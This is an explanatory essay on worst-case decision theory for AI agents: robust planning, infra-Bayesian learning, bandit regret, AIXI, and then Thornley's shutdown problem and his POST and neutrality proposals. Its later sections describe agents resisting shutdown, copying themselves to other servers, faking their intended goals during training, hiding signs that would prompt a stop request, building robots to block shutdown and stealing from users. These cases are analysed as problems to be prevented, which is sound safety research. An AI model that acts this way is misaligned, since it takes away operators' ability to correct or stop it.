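A designer can keep a maxmin agent consistent by giving it a separate range of probabilities at every step. This also makes the worst case easy to compute, and engineers have used it for planning since at least 2005. Learning is harder than planning because the agent has to work out from experience which parts of its environment it can predict.

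### Planning for the worst case

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, usually models the world as a Markov decision process. In each state the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the state and the action. A robust Markov decision process replaces these probabilities with sets of possible probabilities. The agent looks for a policy that performs well against the least favourable model in the set (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*).

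The value V(s) of each state satisfies a worst-case version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s,a) + γ × min over P in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ P(s′)V(s′) }

Here r is the reward, γ is the weight on the next period's value, and 𝒫(s,a) is the set of admissible distributions over the next state s′. The ordinary equation uses one distribution instead of a set and takes no minimum.

Suppose a machine is either running or broken, and γ is 0.8. The agent can run it slowly, which earns 6 and never breaks it, or fast, which earns 8 and breaks it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. A broken machine earns nothing and works again in the next period with a probability between 0.5 and 0.75.

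1. The worst repair probability is 0.5, so V(broken) = 0.8 × (0.5 V(running) + 0.5 V(broken)). This makes V(broken) two-thirds of V(running).
2. Running slowly for ever is worth 6/(1 − 0.8) = 30, which makes a broken machine worth 20.
3. Running fast for one period, with the worst breakage probability, is worth 8 + 0.8 × (0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20) = 29.6. This is less than 30, so the agent runs the machine slowly.

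An agent that used the midpoint of each range would run the machine fast and expect 32.6. In larger problems, the agent can start from any values and apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass cuts the largest error to at most γ times its previous size.

The equation takes the worst breakage probability and the worst repair probability separately, which is correct only if the two are unrelated. Suppose instead that both depend on the spare parts. With cheap parts, the machine breaks with probability 0.3 and the repair works with probability 0.75. With expensive parts, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. Running fast is then worth 30.8 with cheap parts and 35.3 with expensive ones, so it is better than running slowly in both cases. But the equation combines the breakage rate of the cheap parts with the repair rate of the expensive ones, although no machine can have both. It therefore gives running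 fast a value of only 28.6 and ranks running slowly above it.

This is the same enlargement of the prior set that made the urn agent act as if it didn't know how many balls were red. The agent solves one small minimisation for each state and action when the uncertainty is independent, but has to compare whole models when it is linked. In the linked case, the best policy may also depend on past events, because the agent can learn something about repairs from a breakdown.

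### When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

A robust planner, in its basic form, never revises the sets of probability distributions it starts with. A Bayesian learner revises its beliefs, but its strongest guarantees require its hypotheses to include the true environment or something close enough to it, a condition learning theorists call realizability. This condition is implausible for an agent in the open world, because that world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex. If the condition fails, the agent may become confident in a wrong model.

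*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an example in which Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If Alice's strategy is in the class but Bob uses a learning strategy outside it, none of Alice's hypotheses includes Bob's strategy.

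Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, addresses this problem by making each hypothesis a set of distributions. A hypothesis can then describe the regular part of an environment and leave the rest open. The agent must still consider a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis need not be complete. The agent chooses its policy by maxmin. It can also average over some hypotheses with ordinary prior weights and treat others as alternatives without weights.

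The update is designed to avoid the reversals that prior-by-prior updating causes. Aryal and colleagues store each member of the set as a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. If f gives the return from each possible history, this member values it at λ times the expected value of f under μ, plus b. After an observation, the agent does three things:

1. It keeps the part of each distribution that fits the observation, without yet rescaling it.
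2. It adds to each offset the expected return from the branches that did not occur.
3. It rescales the whole set so that a constant return of 0 is worth 0 and a constant return of 1 is worth 1.

We can apply this to Ellsberg's urn, with a prize of 1. Let β, between 0 and 2/3, be the probability of black, so that yellow has probability 2/3 − β. The agent plans to bet on black-or-yellow and then learns that the ball is not yellow. Either plan would have won on yellow, so yellow's share goes into the offset. Step 3 changes nothing here.

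| Bet | Chance from the remaining colours | Offset for yellow | Total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 2/3 − β | 1 − β | 1/3 |
| Black | β | 2/3 − β | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent still bets on black, as it planned, and it doesn't need to add distributions to its set, which the rectangular solution requires. But if yellow had paid nothing, the offsets would be zero and the agent would bet on red. In Siniscalchi's terms, the update keeps dynamic consistency and gives up consequentialism, so Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint about sunk costs applies. The designer also has to fix the return for whole histories in advance, because the agent needs it to compute the offsets.

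### What can a learner guarantee?

The clearest results concern bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, or arms, and sees an outcome after each choice. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) gives each arm an unknown prior set. In every round, an adversary may draw the outcome from any distribution in the chosen arm's set.

In one example, an algorithm sets the traffic lights at two intersections. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema changes unpredictably, perhaps in response to the lights. The algorithm can learn the average number of trips, but cannot be expected to learn the split. An ordinary stochastic bandit would need a fixed reward distribution for each setting of the lights. The usual adversarial methods would need either a limited number of settings or rewards that vary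 regularly between them.

Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic about what it can learn and pessimistic about the rest. It works in cycles:

1. Among the hypotheses that still fit the data, find the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward, and play the arm that is best under it.
2. Repeat that arm until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow down the hypotheses substantially.
3. Discard the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and start again.

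Regret here is the reward the agent could have guaranteed over N rounds if it had known the prior sets, minus the expected reward it gets against the worst adversary. Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than √N, apart from logarithmic factors and a multiplier that depends on the problem. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

The result has four main conditions. Each prior set must restrict only the average outcome, and only through linear equations. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too abruptly. The hypotheses must fit into a finite-dimensional space in a suitable linear way. The multiplier grows with the dimensions of the problem, and also when the equations barely touch the edge of the space of possible outcomes instead of cutting through it.

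The requirement for equations excludes some guarantees a designer might want, such as "this arm's average reward is at least 0.4". Kosoy found that simple examples built on inequalities like this often have poor regret bounds. The benchmark is also weaker than usual, because an algorithm only has to match what it could have guaranteed. If drivers happen to behave well every day, it can miss large gains and still have no regret.

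*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to a broader framework that includes reinforcement learning with finitely many states. Its upper and lower bounds on regret don't match exactly, but they determine which problems have regret that grows as a power of time with an exponent below one. Neither paper shows that a suitable algorithm could run in reasonable time.

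Kosoy and Pathak give the first such result for a special case. The arms and outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that satisfies the same kind of condition on how it cuts the outcome space. Their first algorithm plays each arm for a block of fixed length and has regret of about T^(2/3) over T rounds. Their second ends a block as soon as the outcomes look surprising enough, which reduces regret to about √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring multipliers and logarithms, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Kosoy and Pathak credit OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with finding this improvement. No algorithm can beat √T by more than logarithmic factors, because the problem includes ordinary linear bandits, for which this limit is already known.

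Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm for all cases exists unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. One is to replace the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a finite list. A simplex is the natural way to represent an experiment with a fixed list of possible results, so the hardness arises in ordinary cases too. Another such change is to let the arms form a general polytope. In these cases, even an agent that already knows the true hypothesis would struggle to compute the best arm. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case where planning is easy but learning is still hard.

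### Learning only what is predictable

Partial hypotheses can also be useful for prediction, without rewards or a maxmin rule. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) considers a learner that predicts a car's motion. Physics limits where the car can go next, but the driver chooses among the possibilities, so the learner predicts a set of positions. The prediction is wrong if it leaves out the position the car reaches (overconfidence) or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out (underconfidence).

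In classical online learning, where the true hypothesis gives one answer to each question, the worst-case number of mistakes either stays below a constant or grows in proportion to the number of rounds N. Kosoy proves that ambiguous learning has a third possibility, growth of about √N. The theorem assumes that the set of labels is finite and that the class contains the true hypothesis.

A simple class shows where √N comes from. Each question allows the answers 0 and 1, except for one unknown question that allows only 1. An adversary prepares √N questions and asks each up to √N times, always answering 1 while the learner predicts "0 or 1". If the learner ever narrows its prediction to "1", the adversary answers 0 and moves to the next question. There are then two cases:

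- If the learner narrows its prediction on every question, it makes one overconfident mistake on each, or √N in all.
- If it never narrows its prediction on some question, that question may be the exception, and all √N of its predictions there were underconfident.

The learner has to risk some mistakes to find out what is impossible, since seeing only 1s doesn't show that 0 could never occur. An agent that learns its prior set from experience has a similar problem, because a long run of good outcomes doesn't prove that bad ones are outside the set.

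### Do the agents work in practice?

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. They first gave it a single distribution instead of a set of distributions, and it matched a Bayesian agent exactly in four two-armed bandit problems.

In the next test, one arm paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change every round, perhaps adversarially. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst, it could average 0.3 per round less than the other arm would have paid, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always chose the first arm. But the Bayesian agents had priors that put all their weight on one extreme combination of the two probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge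 that an agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. An opaque box contained $10 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. A second box always contained $1. Taking only the opaque box pays more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent chose correctly above and below that threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so this tested its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

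The most informative experiment used a two-armed bandit with a trap. One arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent didn't know which was which. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was which, but not to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents also had a prior for risk. One acted greedily on its current estimates, and the other used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true. Regret was measured against the best policy for an agent that knew the true world.

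| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for risk | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 99% | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 99% | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
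| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 1% | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 1% | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesian agents with a badly wrong prior, but no better than a greedy Bayesian agent with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the greedy agent. It chose the arm that paid 0.3 almost every time, so it earned less than half of what was available. Because it avoided the better-paying arm, it also gathered little evidence that this arm was safe.

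The wrong prior was also extreme. The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the better-paying, trapped arm. If so, that arm is worth 0.7 minus ten times the probability that the world is risky, which falls below 0.3 once that probability exceeds 4%. A Bayesian agent that started at 10% would probably have avoided the trap as well. The experiment shows that maxmin protects against a prior that dismisses a real danger, but a moderately cautious prior could have done the same.

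Either agent can guard only against dangers that its designers included. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the trap because its set contained risky worlds. Without those worlds, taking the worst case over the rest would not have helped. The bandit algorithms learn which prior set applies, but only from a class of sets that the designer supplies.

Regret still grew linearly in these experiments. This is consistent with the √N theorems, which compare the agent with the best available guarantee rather than with the best policy for the true world. The program handles only finite outcomes and small sets of hypotheses. It has no changing states, so it can't handle even the two-state machine. Aryal and colleagues leave for future work both multi-step decisions and the function approximation that large neural networks rely on.

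### Ignorance in a universal agent

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised agent that considers a vast class of computable environments and gives more weight to simpler ones. No computer could run it exactly. Some of the programs it uses as hypotheses predict the first few observations and then stop, so the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1. No algorithm can identify and remove all such programs.

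The usual interpretation treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose treating it as ignorance instead. The prior set then contains every distribution that fills in the missing probability, and the agent values a policy by its worst case over the set. They compute this value with the Choquet integral, which generalises expected value to non-additive probabilities.

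The interpretation can change what the agent does. In one example, action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a 1/2 chance that the predictions stop before the reward arrives. Rewards in successive periods have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Policy | Missing probability means death | Missing probability means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

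If the missing probability means death, the agent gets no reward afterwards and should choose action 1. If it means ignorance, an agent following the worst-case rule assumes the lowest possible reward, which is 1 per period here, and should choose action 2. The worst-case rule leads to the riskier action because its worst case does not include death. If the lowest possible reward is 0, both interpretations give AIXI's standard value.

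Wyeth and Hutter also extend AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions. Under suitable conditions on the utility function, a program can compute increasingly close lower bounds on the worst-case value, though it cannot determine how close they are. This can fail under the death interpretation, for example when rewards may be negative. The advantage over the death interpretation is purely theoretical, and Wyeth and Hutter caution that interpreting the missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

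### The worst case over several reward models

A developer can also apply a worst-case rule to the agent's goals. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score answers. If several reward models disagree, training could maximise the lowest score instead of the average. This is maxmin over utility functions, which is easy to mistake for incomplete preferences because both use a set of utility functions.

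The earlier career example shows the difference. The scores for pay and fulfilment were (3, 1) for law (A), (2.5, 0.5) for the worse law career (A-minus) and (1, 3) for poetry (B). Requiring both scores to agree left gaps between poetry and each law career. A maxmin agent has no such gaps because it compares only each career's lowest score, which is 1 for A, 0.5 for A-minus and 1 for B. It is therefore indifferent between A and B and prefers B to A-minus.

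The result also depends on when the training process takes the minimum. If it takes the lowest score for each answer separately and then averages over answers, the result is a single reward function, and the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. If it first averages each reward model's scores over all the answers and then takes the lowest average, the agent may prefer to randomise. A fair coin toss between A and B averages 2 on both scores, higher than the minimum of 1 for either career alone. Preferring the coin toss violates independence, but the agent still ranks every pair of options.

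Maxmin over reward models also depends on their scales. Doubling the score for pay raises B's lowest score from 1 to 2 and leaves A's at 1, so a maxmin agent that was indifferent between the two now prefers B (poetry). The same change has no effect on the preferences of an agent that requires the reward models to agree. Whoever sets the scales therefore decides how a maxmin agent trades one goal against another.

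## Why might incomplete preferences make an agent accept shutdown?

An agent that maximises either its expected utility or its lowest score across several reward models may prefer continuing to run over shutting down, or the reverse, and may act on that preference when its operators want to stop it.

Nate Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015. Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) describes a version in which an agent has a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when somebody presses the button, must not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero poses no difficulty, because it doesn't know that anyone could shut it down and couldn't stop them if it did. The problem arises for agents that understand their situation and can act to avoid shutdown, for example by copying themselves to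 another server.

### Where does the motive to interfere come from?

Thornley considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent its pressing, or try to cause it. The three actions differ only in how likely they make it that somebody presses the button. His First Theorem says that an agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. The theorem assumes that:

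- the agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- the agent uses backward induction, at least one step ahead;
- it doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button;
- moving probability between options it is indifferent between makes no difference to it;
- its preferences are transitive;
- if it prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y, and conversely.

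The last assumption matters most. Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 5 to shutting down and 10 to carrying on. If tampering cuts the chance that the button is pressed from 0.9 to 0.1, it raises the agent's expected utility from 5.5 to 9.5.

An agent with no preference between carrying on and shutting down would have no such motive. But an agent with complete preferences can rarely lack a preference between the two. Thornley's Second Theorem applies the small-improvement test to an agent that discovers facts. Its possible trajectories (whole sequences of states and actions up to shutdown) are either short or long, and it discovers between zero and five facts in each. Between trajectories of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If its preferences are complete and it is indifferent between a short and a long trajectory with three facts each, it must prefer a long one with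 four facts to the short one with three. Each short trajectory can therefore be tied with at most one long trajectory, so the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory.

Tampering usually costs time or other resources, which might seem to solve the problem. Thornley's Third Theorem shows why it may not. Suppose an agent earns utility in two periods and is patient enough to prefer (4, 7) to (5, 5), and (5, 5) to (6, 3). Now compare (5, 5) with (5, shutdown), where the agent shuts down before earning anything in the second period. If its preferences are complete and transitive, there are three cases:

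1. It prefers (5, 5). Then it also prefers (4, 7) to (5, shutdown), so it would give up a unit now to avoid shutdown later.
2. It prefers (5, shutdown). Then it also prefers this to (6, 3), so it would give up a unit now to bring shutdown about.
3. It is indifferent. Then it would make both sacrifices.

A more patient agent will make larger sacrifices, and an agent without any patience would be of little use.

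Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* (2024) credits Wentworth with the similar point that the behaviour we want from the agent already implies incomplete preferences. The reason is that we want the agent to spend resources on a better outcome for any given shutdown time, but never on changing that time.

Wentworth thinks this makes shutdown hard, because he expects agents to fill their preferential gaps. Thornley instead concludes that completeness is the axiom to drop. He replies that people seem to keep such gaps, for instance between a career as an accountant and one as a clown.

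### Does asking the agent to stop change its preferences?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Thorstad adds an earlier step to Thornley's set-up, in which a person may request a shutdown, and argues that the request can matter in two ways.

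First, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be harmful. Suppose again that carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down 5. If the request convinces the agent that carrying on has a 5% chance of causing a disaster worth −100, carrying on is worth only 4.5, and the agent prefers to stop. This is the idea behind assistance games, in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences and learns about them from what people do. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a special case of such a game.

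Second, a request turns tampering into disobedience. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will not be indifferent between obeying a request and evading it, even if everything that follows is the same. It therefore violates the assumption that the agent doesn't care about tampering for its own sake.

Neither point refutes the theorem. If a request makes the agent prefer shutdown, the theorem implies that it will try to cause shutdown, and Thorstad accepts that many agents would. The dispute is over what capable agents will want when someone asks them to stop. Thorstad mainly objects to using the theorem to argue that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. That argument requires agents that care so little about human wishes that they ignore an emphatic warning.

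In earlier work, Thornley argues that developers may fail to give agents the goals they intend, because developers sometimes reward the wrong behaviour, agents may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards, and a capable agent might pretend to have the intended goals during training. He expects the same difficulties if developers train an aversion to tampering, even one meant to take priority over every other goal. For example, the agent might learn to avoid only the tampering methods that came up in training. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He suggests that an agent, like his dog, could sometimes disobey without being that dangerous.

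Thorstad is right that the theorem alone doesn't show that agents will resist urgent requests. But evidence of human alarm influences an agent only if its goals make that alarm relevant. An agent that wants only to make paperclips learns little about how to make more of them from a request to stop. Under the second mechanism, an agent that obeys once asked may still prefer that nobody asks, which would give it a reason to interfere earlier by hiding whatever would prompt the request.

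### Why does POST need a further principle?

Thornley's alternative is to train agents to satisfy POST, or Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. Such an agent can prefer a long trajectory that earns $2 to a long one that earns $1, but it has a preferential gap between every short trajectory and every long one. Improving one of the two, even by a large amount, doesn't make the agent prefer it to the other. By contrast, a person with a preferential gap between accountancy and clowning would presumably become a clown for an extra billion dollars.

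POST is about trajectories, but a real agent chooses between lotteries over them. Suppose interfering with the button costs the agent one unit of utility and makes a long trajectory much more likely:

| Action | Utility if short | Utility if long | Chance of short | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 10 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
| Interfere | 4 | 9 | 0.1 | 8.5 |

An expected utility maximiser interferes with the button. We can model an agent that satisfies POST using a multi-utility representation with one function for every number c, which is added to the utility of each long trajectory. All the functions rank trajectories of the same length identically, but their rankings of any short trajectory against any long one differ. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 5.5 + 0.1c, and interfering has 8.5 + 0.9c, so leaving it alone is better when c is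 below −3.75 and interfering is better when c is above it. The agent therefore has a preferential gap between the two actions, and maximality permits it to interfere.

We can't fix this by removing the functions that favour interference. The remaining functions would all have c at or below −3.75, so they would all rank a long trajectory worth 5 lower than a short one worth 5. The agent would then prefer the short one, which POST rules out.

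In the 2024 proposal, Thornley adds a second principle, timestep dominance, which applies to lotteries that give positive probability to the same shutdown times. The agent must prefer one lottery to another if its expected utility is at least as high given each of those times and higher given at least one. In the example, leaving the button alone is better by 5 to 4 if the trajectory is short and by 10 to 9 if it is long. The agent must therefore leave the button alone, regardless of the shift in probability from 0.9 to 0.1.

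Thornley hopes that all resistance has this form. An agent can't use the same resources both to resist shutdown and to pursue its goals, so for each possible shutdown time it would do at least as well by using them only for its goals.

### A conflict with independence

A multi-utility representation could not produce this preference because such a representation implies independence, which can conflict with timestep dominance. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets the result of its action or a long trajectory worth 0. Under independence, the coin toss should not affect how the agent ranks the two actions.

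| Action, mixed equally with a long trajectory worth 0 | Expected utility if short | Expected utility if long |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 0.5 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91 |
| Interfere | 4 | 4.05 ÷ 0.95 = 4.26 |

Leaving the button alone is still better if the trajectory is short, but it is now much worse if the trajectory is long. Among the long trajectories, those worth 0 outnumber the good ones ten to one if the agent leaves the button alone, whereas nearly half are good if it interferes. Timestep dominance therefore no longer ranks the two actions. It still allows the agent to prefer leaving the button alone, so this example shows only that mixing can remove the ranking.

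Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, accepts that his agents violate independence, and gives an example in which a preference completely reverses. Lottery X gives a short trajectory worth 1 with probability 0.8 and a long one worth 6 with probability 0.2. Lottery Y gives a short trajectory worth 1 with probability 0.2 and a long one worth 5 with probability 0.8. The agent prefers X, because the short trajectories are worth the same and X's long trajectory is worth more. But if we mix each lottery equally with a long trajectory worth 1, the long trajectories average 1.83 for X and 2.78 for Y, so the agent must prefer the mixture with Y.

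### From timestep dominance to neutrality

In 2024, Thornley treated timestep dominance as a second thing to train, and expected that training for POST would make it easier. In the 2025 paper, he instead derives a more general version, which he calls neutrality, from POST and conditions that he expects competent agents to meet anyway. Roughly, a neutral agent never pays to move probability between trajectories of different lengths. The argument has four steps:

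1. POST and three further conditions imply that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries, meaning lotteries that give positive probability to exactly the same lengths.
2. If an agent has no preference between several outcomes, it prefers not to pay to change their probabilities.
3. Changing the chances of different lengths means moving probability between parts of a lottery that the agent doesn't rank, so it won't pay to do so.
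4. If resisting shutdown always costs something, there is always a way of not resisting that the agent prefers. By maximality, it never resists.

Thornley illustrates the second step with an ice-cream shop that decides your flavour by spinning a wheel. You have no preference between the flavours, and the seller offers to bias the wheel for a dollar. Thornley thinks you would refuse, whether you are indifferent between the flavours or have gaps between them. Refusal follows from expected utility theory if you are indifferent, because you would be paying for nothing, but it is a substantive extra assumption if you have gaps. The multi-utility agent above satisfied POST but did not prefer to keep its unit of utility.

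He gives two further arguments for the assumption. First, if you let the wheel decide on Mondays, when you could simply choose a flavour, it would be strange to pay to influence it on Tuesdays. Second, developers will tend to train out such payments. An office robot does no harm by picking at random between two identical cups of coffee, but it wastes its user's money if it pays the barista extra for the right-hand cup. The training argument seems better for a designer, who only needs the agent to behave this way, but it is less reassuring about unfamiliar situations, where training has not tested the habit.

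Thornley argues that a competent agent is never certain how long a trajectory an option will produce, so a preferential gap between short and long trajectories need not make it resist shutdown at random, say half the time. If resisting leaves a 1% chance of early shutdown and complying leaves a 1% chance of a late one, both options give some probability to each length. They are therefore same-length lotteries, and neutrality applies. An agent that gave some length zero probability could never revise that, whatever evidence it saw, and might accept absurd bets against that length. But a trained network may well treat very small probabilities as zero in some of its choices, and in those cases the argument would not rule out random resistance.

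*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* then strengthens neutrality into neutrality+, a rule that covers every choice between same-length lotteries over finitely many lengths. The agent works out each action's expected utility given each length, adds up the results without weighting them by the probabilities of the lengths, and picks the action with the largest total. In the example, leaving the button alone scores 15 and interfering scores 13.

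The sum requires a common scale for utilities at different trajectory lengths, so developers have to train the agent to have one. To make a dollar count equally in short and long trajectories, they could train the agent to be indifferent between two lotteries. The first gives a 50% chance each of a short trajectory with $1 and a long one with nothing, and the second gives a 50% chance each of a short trajectory with nothing and a long one with $1. The derivation also uses transitivity and a weak form of independence that applies only to lotteries with the same probability of each length.

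Thornley points out that the agent would have complete preferences over all its actual options in deployment, because Neutrality+ ranks all same-length lotteries and he expects deployed agents to face no others. The gaps in its preferences matter during training, where they lead it to ignore the probabilities of different lengths. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which is about training such agents, describes neutrality as "theorized" to prevent resistance to shutdown.

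### Will the agent invest for a future it may not have?

Timestep dominance and neutrality don't always determine whether an agent should invest. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 for its user now, or earn nothing now and $3 in the next period if it is still running. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes late, so neither option dominates. An agent with only these principles might choose at random.

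Under Neutrality+, the agent invests, because investing scores 0 in the short trajectory and 3 in the long one, for a total of 3, while taking the dollar scores 1 in each, for a total of 2. Developers can also weight the lengths. If they want the agent to plan as if early shutdown were unlikely, they can make a dollar count for less in short trajectories. In this example, the agent invests if the long trajectory has more than a third of the total weight.

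However, these weights don't change after training. If the actual chance of early shutdown rose from 1% to 99% regardless of what the agent did, the scores would still be 2 and 3, and the agent would keep investing. Thornley criticises earlier proposals by Stuart Armstrong and Koen Holtman because their agents invest even when shutdown will almost certainly come before the investment pays off. His own agents can start with more sensible weights, but under neutrality+ they can't adjust them when circumstances change.

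Another worry is that an agent that won't sacrifice anything to avoid shutdown won't sacrifice anything to avoid damage either. Thornley responds by defining a trajectory's length as the time until the agent receives a shutdown signal. A litter-collecting robot crushed by a car in the first timestep therefore still has a trajectory that lasts until the signal. Suppose the robot expects the signal at the fifth timestep. Crossing the road through traffic gives it an even chance of scoring 4 or 0, for an average of 2, while waiting for a gap scores 3, so it waits.

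### Can very unlikely conditions drive its choices?

Because a neutral agent considers each length separately, an outcome with a 1% probability can count as much as one with a 99% probability. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can work for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running afterwards, it earns another $100.

| Action | Balance if short | Balance if long | Chance of short | Expected balance |
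|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | $1 | $101 | 1% | $100 |
| Steal | $2 | $102 | 99% | $3 |

Stealing is better by $1 for either length, so a neutral agent steals, although this costs its user $97 on average.

Thorstad compares this with a bad argument against paying taxes. Either you will go to jail for not paying or you won't, and either way you would rather keep the money. The argument ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had discussed a similar example from the philosopher James Joyce, about paying $10 to somebody who might otherwise smash your windscreen. You should pay because you prefer losing $10 to losing the windscreen. An agent that satisfies POST has no preference between a short trajectory and a long one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

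That seems right, but it doesn't answer the complaint. The user does prefer $101 to $2 and would want an agent that did too. Thornley admits this recklessness is a drawback, but replies that any agent short of perfect alignment will sometimes do things we dislike, and that we can at least shut this one down and retrain it. If retraining lowers the value of stealing from 2 to 0, the agent works instead. This reply is reasonable for small thefts that somebody notices, but much weaker for irreversible harm, since the agent gives no weight to the fact that its action will probably get it shut down.

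The length of a trajectory can also be evidence of how powerful the agent is. Suppose an agent thinks that if it resists shutdown and survives, it must be powerful enough to make ten paperclips in the next period instead of two. Given a long trajectory, resisting may then look better than not resisting, so neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore prefer to resist feebly, which in his illustration raises its chance of avoiding early shutdown only from 0.1 to 0.1001. He also expects the effect to fade as the agent learns what it can do.

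A related problem is "managing the news". Suppose an agent has earned $2 by the time it learns its prospects. With probability 0.5 the news is bad, and the agent will run for another period but earn nothing. Otherwise the news is good, and the agent could earn another $3, but its operators will probably shut it down first. Before the news arrives, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the news is good.

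| Plan | Short, $2 | Long, $2 | Long, $5 | Average if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't interfere | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | $2.50 |
| Build the robot | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3.33 |

The short trajectories are worth $2 whether or not the agent builds the robot, so a neutral agent builds it if doing so is free. This is because interfering changes the mix of good and bad long trajectories, which also causes the violation of independence. Once the news has arrived, the agent would not pay to resist.

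Thornley's main reply is that building such a robot costs something. Under neutrality+, with dollars counting equally at both lengths, the total is $4.50 if the agent doesn't build the robot and $5.33 minus twice the robot's cost if it does. The agent would therefore not build a robot that cost more than about 42 cents. He adds that secrecy only helps the agent avoid early shutdown, so the agent won't pay extra for it and operators would probably notice the cheapest attempt.

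He gives a similar answer to the worry that money pumps against independence might lead the agent to rewrite its own preferences. Rewriting them would take effort and probably be visible, and the most profitable version would make the agent shut itself down immediately after any news except the very best. He calls this quite benign, and it is benign for safety, but an agent that nearly always switched itself off would not be much use. In both cases the protection depends on how much effort the agent needs to commit itself, and a software agent might only need to write a short script.

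### Interference as a side effect

Under timestep dominance, an agent has no reason to give anything up to interfere with shutdown, but it could still interfere by accident. In Thornley's 2024 example, an agent builds a lemonade stand in the best place for selling lemonade, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. The 2025 version uses a paperclip factory. Moving the factory would mean fewer paperclips, so not interfering no longer dominates interfering.

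Thornley suggests installing several shutdown mechanisms, since an agent is very unlikely to block all of them by chance. This should work for an agent running a lemonade stand, but it is less convincing when pursuing a single aim could lead the agent to block every mechanism. An agent whose job is to keep intruders out of a computer network might close each remote connection that its operators could use to stop it, even if it had no interest in its own survival. The operators would have to make preserving shutdown access part of the task and check that the agent did so.

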